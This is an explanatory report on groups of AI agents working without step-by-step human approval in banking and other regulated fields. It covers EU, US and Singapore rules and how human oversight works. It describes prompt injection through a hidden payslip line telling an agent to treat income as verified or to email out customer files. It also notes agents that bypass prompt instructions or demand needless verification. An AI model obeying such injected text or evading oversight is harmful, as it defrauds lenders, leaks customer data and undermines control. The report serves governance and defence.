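# Requirements for groups of AI agents that work without human supervision in regulated settings

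## Agents, groups of agents and unsupervised work

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out a task by taking actions in other computer systems. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect each other's information or actions. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies are interested in these systems because they could complete a whole task, such as opening a credit account or preparing patient records for research, without an employee approving each step. These organisations also have legal duties about how they make decisions and handle data. Before agents can work this way, the organisation needs ways to divide the work and prove whose authority each agent acts on. It also needs security, records, testing and a way for people to stop the system.

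Regulators already treat this as a practical problem. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee that monitors the UK financial system wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and the interactions among several.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes three steps in this loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome, then starts again.

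An agent might check an applicant's income for a credit account. The surrounding software, called a harness, sends the model its instructions and the application form. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a document reader, and the file to open. The harness runs the document reader and adds the payslip figures to the text that the model receives next. The model's next output may call for a bank statement and, if its figures don't match the payslip, a later one may call for a third document. This loop ends when the model returns a result or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. Nobody writes out the full sequence in advance, which for Reid and colleagues distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program that calls a language model. Surveys often define agents more loosely, so their counts include some software that follows a fairly fixed sequence.

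A *tool* is any outside function that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email or a payment. One agent can also serve as a tool for another. *Memory* is text that the harness stores and returns to the model, within one task or across many. A *credential* is a password, key or digital token that the agent's software presents to another system to gain access. The bank's customer database checks the credential, not the reasoning behind the request, so an agent that holds a manager's credential can do what the manager can do, even if its instructions forbid it. *Logs* are the running record of what the agent received, produced and did. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists logging among the core components of an agent. It also lists controls: limits on access, automatic checks known as guardrails,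 and requirements for human approval.

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text that an agent reads takes effect as an instruction. It works because the model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. A dishonest applicant could add a line to a payslip in white type, which an employee would not notice, telling any automated reader to treat the income as verified. The model might follow it. If the agent also had access to email and customer files, another line could direct it to send those files to a stranger. IMDA rates an agent that can reach the open web as more exposed than one that reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff. An agent that handles credit applications cannot avoid much of this exposure, because its job is to read documents from people the bank does not know.

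### Three ways to arrange a group

Several agents form a multi-agent system only if they are linked. Reid and colleagues define a link broadly, as a structured request, a message in ordinary language, or a file that one agent writes and another reads. Two copies of the same agent count as two agents if each has its own context. Once agents are linked, each agent's behaviour depends partly on the others, and the group can behave in ways that cannot be fully predicted from any single agent's design. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents do their jobs, but the customer gets contradictory answers.

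Organisations accept this complication because agents can specialise and work in parallel. For a regulated firm, the more interesting reason may be that each agent can have its own narrow set of tools and permissions, so the agent that reads payslips need not be able to open accounts.

IMDA describes three simple patterns:

- **Sequential.** Agents work one after another, and each one's output becomes the next one's input. An example of such a sequence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, who studied systems in real use. One of these helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, always in that order. In a sequential group a separate agent would take each step.
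- **Supervisor.** One agent, also known as an orchestrator, divides the task, calls specialist agents and assembles their results. For a credit account it might send the passport to an identity agent and the payslips to an income agent, then order a second income check if the first came back unclear.
- **Swarm.** Agents work at the same time and hand over to each other as needed. In an inquiry into suspicious payments, one agent might trace accounts while another reads correspondence, and either could pass a company name to a third that searches business registers.

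A sequence suits a well-defined task with known steps, and a swarm may suit an open-ended one. Many systems mix the patterns. The choice also affects how easily an organisation can later tell which agent did what. This is easier with a sequence, where the order is fixed beforehand, than with a swarm, where someone has to reconstruct it. Any of the three patterns can run inside one company or across several, and Reid and colleagues use this distinction to sort systems into three tiers of governance.

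### Action space and autonomy

IMDA separates two properties of an agent that people often treat as the same. The *action space* is the range of things the agent can do, and it depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on those tools. *Autonomy* is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved.

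The framework illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent. With a small action space and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read one. With a similarly small action space and more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything. With a large action space and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. With a large action space and a lot of autonomy, it can write code, run the tests and release new features on its own.

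The two properties also affect risk differently. IMDA treats the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in how severe a failure would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely a failure is. So an organisation can let an agent choose its own steps and still limit the damage, if none of the available steps can do much harm. This limit does not apply to what IMDA calls a computer use agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would and can therefore do nearly anything a person at that computer could.

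For the human side of autonomy, the framework sets out four levels of involvement. The last column here applies them to the credit account.

| Level | When a person must approve | Credit account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | An employee approves each document request and each database query |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also take over or pause the agent at any time | An employee approves the new customer entry before the agent writes it |
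| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount | An employee approves only credit limits above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit the actions afterwards | The agents open the account, and staff later audit a sample |

### Unsupervised, unmonitored and unaccountable

*Unsupervised operation* means that agents complete tasks without a person approving the steps. Systems at the fourth level always work this way, while those at the third do so for long stretches, whenever a case raises nothing critical. People may still monitor an unsupervised system and be able to stop it, and someone must be accountable for it.

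A case in IMDA's framework shows that a company can monitor an agent's actions without approving each one in advance. Dayos, which sells agents for business software, replaced its own IT help desk with an agent. It first scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer. The employee who raised the ticket confirms or rejects the proposed fix, but nobody responsible for the system approves it. The agent stores its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a designated reviewer audits a selection of these records biweekly. For another 30% of tickets, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes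 security changes. The figures come from Dayos, which sells the product they describe.

The first tier is unsupervised but monitored. This is defensible mostly because every action in it is reversible, so people can still correct any errors that an audit finds days later. Dayos would find it harder to justify the same arrangement for irreversible actions, such as disclosing a medical record. Real-time monitoring also has limits, because agents work at machine speed and, as Reid and colleagues point out, a failure can spread through a group faster than a person can intervene.

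A company can monitor a system closely without making anyone accountable for it. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who is answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it, much as managers answer for their staff. But an employee can lose a job or be sued, and that prospect influences how the employee behaves. The same threats can't deter a software process that may exist for only a few minutes, so the incentive to take care has to apply to people.

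Unsupervised work does not require much autonomy. A sequence of agents that follows a strict procedure, with no one approving anything, is unsupervised but decides very little for itself. Much of the confusion in published figures comes from treating unsupervised work and autonomy as the same thing.

### What makes a setting regulated

In this report, a setting is regulated if the organisation has certain duties for a task regardless of who or what performs it. The organisation may have to explain a decision to the person affected, keep records of how it reached the decision, protect the data it used, and answer to a supervisory authority that can inspect and punish it. For instance, a UK bank answers to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

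Groups of agents make each of these requirements harder to meet. A lender that refuses credit may owe the applicant a reason, and if three agents contributed, the real reason may be how one of them summarised a document for the next. Records must then cover the handovers as well as the final answer. Data protection is harder because agents usually need to share context and intermediate results, which IMDA warns makes sensitive data more likely to end up in a log or with a less secure agent. An inspector who asks why the system acted as it did is also unlikely to accept an answer that only attributes the action to the model.

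Regulated work also tends to give slow feedback. Pan and colleagues found that developers of coding agents can compile and test the output immediately, whereas the insurance agents in their study received feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval. Public test data was lacking too, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A wrong decision can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, which is a reason to be cautious about removing the person who might have caught it.

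### What organisations have deployed

As of December 2026, large organisations commonly use agents but rarely connect them into groups on purpose. Reid and colleagues found this pattern in mid-2026 when they consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. The main exception was programming, where commercial products already start several worker agents under an orchestrator. Internal agents also sometimes interacted by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

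Customer-facing systems were narrower still. They turned submitted documents into structured data, or answered queries from a handbook and declined when they found no relevant source. Some had a router agent that passed the query to a specialist, but the router handed over the entire context and stopped, and often only one agent was active at a time. This design leaves little room for agents to misunderstand each other, so it provides little evidence about how more ambitious groups would behave. The consultations were also too few to establish how common these patterns are (the report thanks ten people for them).

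The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. The same share used them to support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

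Two per cent of 105 firms is about two, but more than two may run agents unsupervised. Some of the 46% may well have agents that follow fixed rules with nobody approving each action, which is unsupervised work with little autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The word "autonomy" almost certainly has different meanings in the two surveys. The UK survey's results on controls are less ambiguous. Of the firms that answered in full, 94% had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

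Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. They surveyed 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed the teams behind 20 cases that they studied more closely. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% reported at most ten steps, and 47% fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agents followed a workflow that people had set in advance. Only 8% of the surveyed systems mainly served other software, which fits the Australian finding that agents seldom work for other agents. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and gathered the data between April and November 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the step counts are probably too low now, and the researchers advise against reading them as fixed estimates of prevalence.

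Use of agents is growing, at least among big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Willingness to drop human review is harder to track. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents either let some changes to live software go through on automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75% one month before. Practice does not usually change that quickly, and a different mix of respondents could produce the same drop.

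Even the lower figure is far above anything that UK financial firms report for payments or customer decisions. Reid and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a program can check code and errors surface fast, while in a field such as law a qualified person has to judge the result. An organisation that wants agents to decide on credit or handle patient data without human approval has to find a way to check their work, as a test suite does for code.

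## What the law and regulators require of deployers

The law already requires some of this checking, and the European Union (EU) will require more from December 2027. The texts on AI agents differ widely in legal force. Binding law carries penalties, and courts ultimately decide what it means. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what its examiners look for, and a firm can often depart from it if it manages the risk in another way. A voluntary framework recommends good practice, and firms aren't fined for ignoring it.

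EU law divides the duties between *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own loan-screening agents is both, so it cannot leave the provider's duties to a supplier.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, price life or health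 insurance, or evaluate a person's creditworthiness.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and not on how autonomous it is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot make a credit-scoring system low-risk by adding an employee who approves each result. By the same reasoning, an agent that resets passwords does not become high-risk just because nobody supervises it.

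Human involvement does matter for the Commission's "filter" exemption. A system with a use on the list can still avoid the high-risk category if it does not profile people and only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work a person has already finished. One of the Commission's examples is a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer, who must still review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Without the officer, the summary would become the basis of the decision, and the exemption would be hard to defend. Groups of agents that work unsupervised will therefore seldom qualify.

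The entry on credit covers loans to people but not loans to companies, even where the owner personally backs the loan. The Commission would also leave out leisure loans and premium credit cards, because it does not regard them as essential services. The entry excludes systems that only set prices, but includes those that assess creditworthiness and set the price in a single process. Fraud detection has its own exception. Checks against money laundering are also excluded, unless the same system evaluates creditworthiness.

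Many companies will adapt a general-purpose agent to new work. If the supplier markets the agent for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's sales examples show high-risk uses. If the supplier has properly excluded those uses and a bank uses the agent for credit scoring anyway, the bank changes the intended purpose and can take on the provider's duties.

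The bank may then get little help from the original supplier. The amended Act (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) normally requires the supplier to hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Logs and the deployer's other duties

Article 12 of the Act sets out in general terms what a high-risk system must be able to record (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the provision). The system must allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

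The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For a credit system, it does not specify whether the log must include messages between agents, but it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which suggests including them. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* after building agents that check new customers' identities for a consumer credit product. They had to treat messages between agents, rather than individual model calls, as the main unit of evidence.

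Article 26 covers what the deployer must do once the system is running. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, a duty that goes together with the design requirements of Article 14;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
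- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or assists in making them.

Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, and they keep the logs with the records that the same law already requires.

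Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A borrower may dispute a refused loan much later than that, so a lender that deletes its logs after six months could be unable to explain the decision. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. When a supplier hosts the agents, the deployer needs a contract that gives it access to the logs.

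### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

As of December 2026, Articles 12 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators delayed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

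Other parts of the Act already apply. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and people must be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system. The consultation on the classification guidelines closed in June. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expected a final version before the high-risk duties begin. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark.

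Systems already in service by the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption suits products that stay the same for years, but companies revise agents much more often, by replacing the underlying model, adding a tool or rewriting the instructions. A bank could therefore lose the exemption through an upgrade its engineers consider routine.

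### Whether the Act fits groups of agents

Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* argues that the Act's main provisions assume each provider can assess the risks of its own system. Groups of agents undermine this assumption because individually safe agents can cause harm when they interact. If the agents belong to different companies, each company sees only its own part and reports an incident from its own logs, so no report describes the interaction that caused it.

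The Act requires a provider to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks, but the provider cannot test its agent before release with every other agent it might interact with. The provider also cannot plausibly call these interactions unforeseeable, because open protocols exist to make them easy.

Nugteren supports the point about interaction with an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. A pair of language models, each safe by its developer's standards, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The experiment was about adversaries who deliberately combine models to get around their safeguards. It shows that testing each model separately can miss a danger, but it is weak evidence of how often a bank's own agents would cause harm by accident.

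Where several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the Commission's draft would treat them as a single system, and it explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the combined system shapes the decision. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a credit assessment among five agents that each perform a small procedural task. A component can stay outside that category only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the individual case.

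For a group that one organisation runs, this answers most of the objection. The duties attach to the whole system, and the organisation can test the agents together and keep all their logs. Some practical questions remain, such as when an agent that adapts through stored memory has changed enough to need a new assessment. Nugteren welcomes the draft but points out that it only covers configurations with a purpose listed in Annex III. The draft does not cover separately controlled agents that together cause harm when no single configuration has such a purpose. The objection is much stronger for those agents, and no interpretation of the current list would remove it.

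The "Risk Jump" proposed by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo would make any system high-risk once its autonomy passes a threshold, whatever its field. Nugteren thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would also weigh whether the agent can start actions unprompted and which tools it has. That refinement seems necessary, because a threshold based only on autonomy would catch an agent that freely explores a search engine and could miss one that moves customers' money under strict rules.

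### What American banks must rely on

US bank regulators have left agents out of their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. This guidance replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should test and control the models they use. It excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance still covers other AI models and is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

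In a loan-screening group, SR 26-2 covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not the agent that reads the payslips and passes the figures to it, even though a misread income would distort the score. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, so banks cannot rely on that instead.

Agents are still subject to the rules that apply to everything a bank does. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, SR 26-2 recommends that banks use their general risk management and governance to choose controls for tools outside its scope. Statutes also apply whatever technology a bank uses. For example, a lender must give a refused applicant the actual reasons for the refusal. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they will if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices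 or a breach of law. A bank therefore has to write its own standard for agents and be ready to defend it. Applying the methods of SR 26-2 to agents anyway is probably the easiest choice to defend.

Ordinary governance can catch serious faults in agents. In the system that Guda and colleagues built, agents followed a superseded policy and kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Nobody could match the system's logs of tool use to customers' cases, either. Internal audit, rather than simulated attacks, found both faults, and finding them required no new rule on agents. This is the builders' own account of one deployment.

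More specific guidance may follow. In April, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators were questioning banks about AI but not yet telling them what to do.

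By contrast, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, treats agents as a supervisory topic in its 2026 oversight report. Guda and colleagues include FINRA's guidance among the sources of the controls they recommend. The guidance does not fill the gap for lenders, because FINRA supervises brokers and not a bank's loan department.

### Singapore's framework and other texts on agents

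Singapore has published much more detailed advice, which organisations are free to ignore. IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework for agents in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The advice has four parts:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation decides whether a task suits agents at all, then limits the tools, data and systems they can reach.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It allocates responsibility among its own staff and its suppliers, and chooses the steps that need human approval. Version 1.5 also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may have stopped reading.
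- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It tests the agents before release, introduces them gradually and monitors them afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what the agents can do and which data they can reach, and trains employees so that they keep the skills to do the work themselves.

The new version lists risks specific to groups of agents. Agents can multiply within a company until nobody manages them centrally. Agents on the same task can interpret a request differently and work towards different goals. Pricing agents at competing firms could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, even if nobody told them to collude. IMDA also warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents interact. The factors in the risk assessment now include the complexity of the system and the use of agents from outside suppliers. IMDA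 acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

IMDA illustrates its framework with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and keeping them away from financial transactions. It says companies should enforce human approval through the surrounding software where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. They should also avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. This last point reflects OpenClaw's particular weaknesses, whereas the framework as a whole accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

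Official texts in the UK and Australia also address agents without creating new duties for deployers. In its remarks on agents, the Bank of England assesses risks to the financial system. The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government sets out voluntary controls for organisations. Agencies from both countries contributed to the Five Eyes guidance on securing agents.

### One loan-screening system in three cities

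Suppose an international bank with more than $30 billion in assets builds a group of agents to handle ordinary consumer loans. An orchestrator receives each application. One agent reads the payslips, another checks the passport and documents for forgery, and a third runs a conventional scoring model and grants or refuses the loan. Nobody approves individual decisions. The bank starts using the group in Frankfurt, New York and Singapore on 1 March 2027.

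| | Frankfurt | New York | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text that addresses agents | AI Act, with draft guidelines on linked agents | SR 26-2, which leaves them out | IMDA's framework |
| Force of that text | The Act is binding; the guidelines are not | Supervisory guidance | Voluntary |
| What applies on 1 March 2027 | Banking and data protection law, and the parts of the AI Act already in force | Credit and banking law; SR 26-2 for the scoring model only | Banking and data protection law |
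| Next fixed date | 2 December 2027 | None | None |

The group in Frankfurt is high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals. The agent that reads payslips counts as part of that high-risk group because its figures are used in the credit decision.

The forgery agent is harder to classify. The Commission would leave a fraud-detection system outside the credit entry even if its output later informs a credit assessment, but it would also assess linked agents together when their joint output influences a decision. A bank could argue either way, and the safer choice is to treat the forgery agent as part of the high-risk system.

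Because the group enters service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the bank significantly changes its design on or after that date. Adding an agent in 2028 that sets each customer's credit limit, for example, would very likely count as a significant change. The bank would then have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, including logging, human oversight and notices to applicants. Lenders that deploy high-risk credit systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, though they can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. Whether or not those duties apply, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone, starting with the first application the group handles.

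In New York, the bank must be able from the first day to give a refused applicant accurate reasons. Its model-risk staff would test the scoring model under SR 26-2, but the bank would have to decide for itself how to test the agents around the model.

In Singapore, IMDA's advice would lead the bank to consider how serious and how reversible each action is. The bank might let the agents approve small loans but have them refer refusals to an employee, since a person who needs the money may not be able to wait for an appeal. The framework does not require this.

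The bank could build a separate version for each city, but most of the engineering would be the same. Logs that link every agent's contribution to a particular application would help the bank explain a refusal in New York and prepare for Article 12 in Frankfurt. Adding the logs after launch would be harder, and the bank could not recover evidence the agents had never recorded.

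## Human oversight when nobody approves each step

Logs help a bank explain a decision afterwards, but somebody also has to be able to notice problems and step in while the agents are still working. *Human oversight* is the ability of named people to understand a system, intervene in it and stop it.

Oversight requires the same people to understand what the agents are doing and have the power to intervene. Companies often count approval, monitoring or accountability as oversight, but each can exist without it. An approval rule makes the agents wait until a person accepts or rejects a particular action, but an employee who clicks through 300 requests a day without understanding them oversees very little. Monitoring means watching what the agents do. An analyst who sees loan refusals double overnight but has to ask another department to halt the agents is monitoring them without overseeing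 them. Accountability means that someone answers for the outcome, but that person may be an executive who has never seen the system run.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

For high-risk systems in the EU, oversight will become a legal duty on the same postponed timetable as logging. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

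- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Human oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Guda and colleagues take this to mean that a more autonomous agent needs stronger oversight. They also argue that an agent with its own credentials and no person empowered to stop it does not comply with Article 14, even if nobody attacks it.

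The "safe state" is harder to reach with several agents than with one. If an overseer halts a group of lending agents after one has opened an account but before another has finished the identity check, the customer may be left with a working account even though nobody has verified their identity.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR restricts

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers the design of a whole system, Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

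A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A fully automated decision can use health data and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

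The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so applicants don't have to object before it protects them.

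The SCHUFA judgment makes it risky to have an employee take the final step after a group of agents and call the result a human decision. If the employee nearly always follows the scoring agent, the score may be the real decision. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so extending the reasoning to agents inside one bank is an inference. A bank that rents a scoring agent from a supplier is much closer to the facts of the case.

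Even so, Article 22 does not require a person to take part in every decision. If one of the exceptions applies, a group of agents can refuse a loan on its own, as long as the bank has someone available for applicants who challenge the refusal.

### Whether oversight means reviewing every action

Critics of unsupervised agents could use these rules to make the following argument:

1. The law demands effective human oversight.
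2. Groups of agents act faster than people can review.
3. Effective oversight means reviewing each action.
4. Therefore, unsupervised groups cannot lawfully do high-risk work.

The first premise is true of high-risk systems in the EU once the duties begin, but not everywhere. Singapore's advice on oversight, for example, is voluntary.

Suppose a bank's group of lending agents takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes about 333 hours. If an employee can review carefully for seven hours a day, the bank needs 48 reviewers, which may be more than the staff it hoped to free.

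Reviewing finished decisions takes far less work than reviewing every action. If the group handles 500 loan applications a day, with 20 actions each, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each application, the bank needs 12 reviewers. They would miss more errors, however, because an income figure that one agent misread early on looks normal in the final file unless the reviewer opens the payslip. Software can hold an action until someone has reviewed it, so the obstacles to full review are cost and delay, and neither would excuse a bank from a legal duty to review every action.

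The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is the weakest. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, and approving each output is not on the list. The article requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The article contains no general check for all high-risk systems, so this rule can't be read as merely adding a second person to one. Requiring a person to approve every significant decision in advance would also leave the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR with nothing to permit.

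A power to stop the agents is only nominal, however, if nobody is attentive enough to use it. Suppose the income agent starts reading annual salaries as monthly ones. The supervisor has a working stop button, but the screen shows thousands of actions as successfully completed, so the group approves unaffordable loans all afternoon. It would be hard to call this system "effectively" overseen, as Article 14 requires.

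The reply shows that a stop button is not enough, but the third premise still fails. The supervisor needed a warning, such as an alert that average incomes had jumped twelvefold since the morning. A more defensible premise is that overseers must learn of a fault in time, and with enough information, to prevent or repair the harm. This supports the narrower conclusion that a group of agents can do high-risk work unsupervised where people can still correct its mistakes after noticing them. If an action is irreversible and has serious consequences, someone has to review it beforehand, or a fixed limit has to keep the possible damage small. Courts have not yet ruled on this reading because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

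### Automation bias

Requiring a person to approve each action may not help much either, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases, with suggestions from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received sound suggestions scored about 85% on average, compared with about 73% for those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

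The trial was small, and the doctors were solving cases rather than working through a queue of approvals. But it suggests that awareness is not enough, and awareness is all that Article 14 explicitly requires on this point. The trial also had errors in half its cases, far more than a reviewer of a good system would see, and people probably become less watchful when errors are rare.

Reviewers may also agree with an AI to protect themselves from blame. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice claim against a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A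 reviewer who expects to be judged this way has a reason to accept a doubtful flag, and the resulting approval looks the same as one caused by inattention.

A second experiment by the same research group suggests a partial remedy, which is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the agent's answer. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The experiment measured blame, not accuracy, but reading first is still a sensible protection against automation bias. It makes each review slower, so it is practical only if there are fewer reviews.

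### Alternatives to approving every action

The most direct way to reduce reviews is to require approval only for certain actions. IMDA suggests approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. If one action in 20 needs approval, the lending group's 10,000 actions produce 500 requests. At two minutes each, they take about 17 hours, so three employees could handle them with some time left for the difficult ones.

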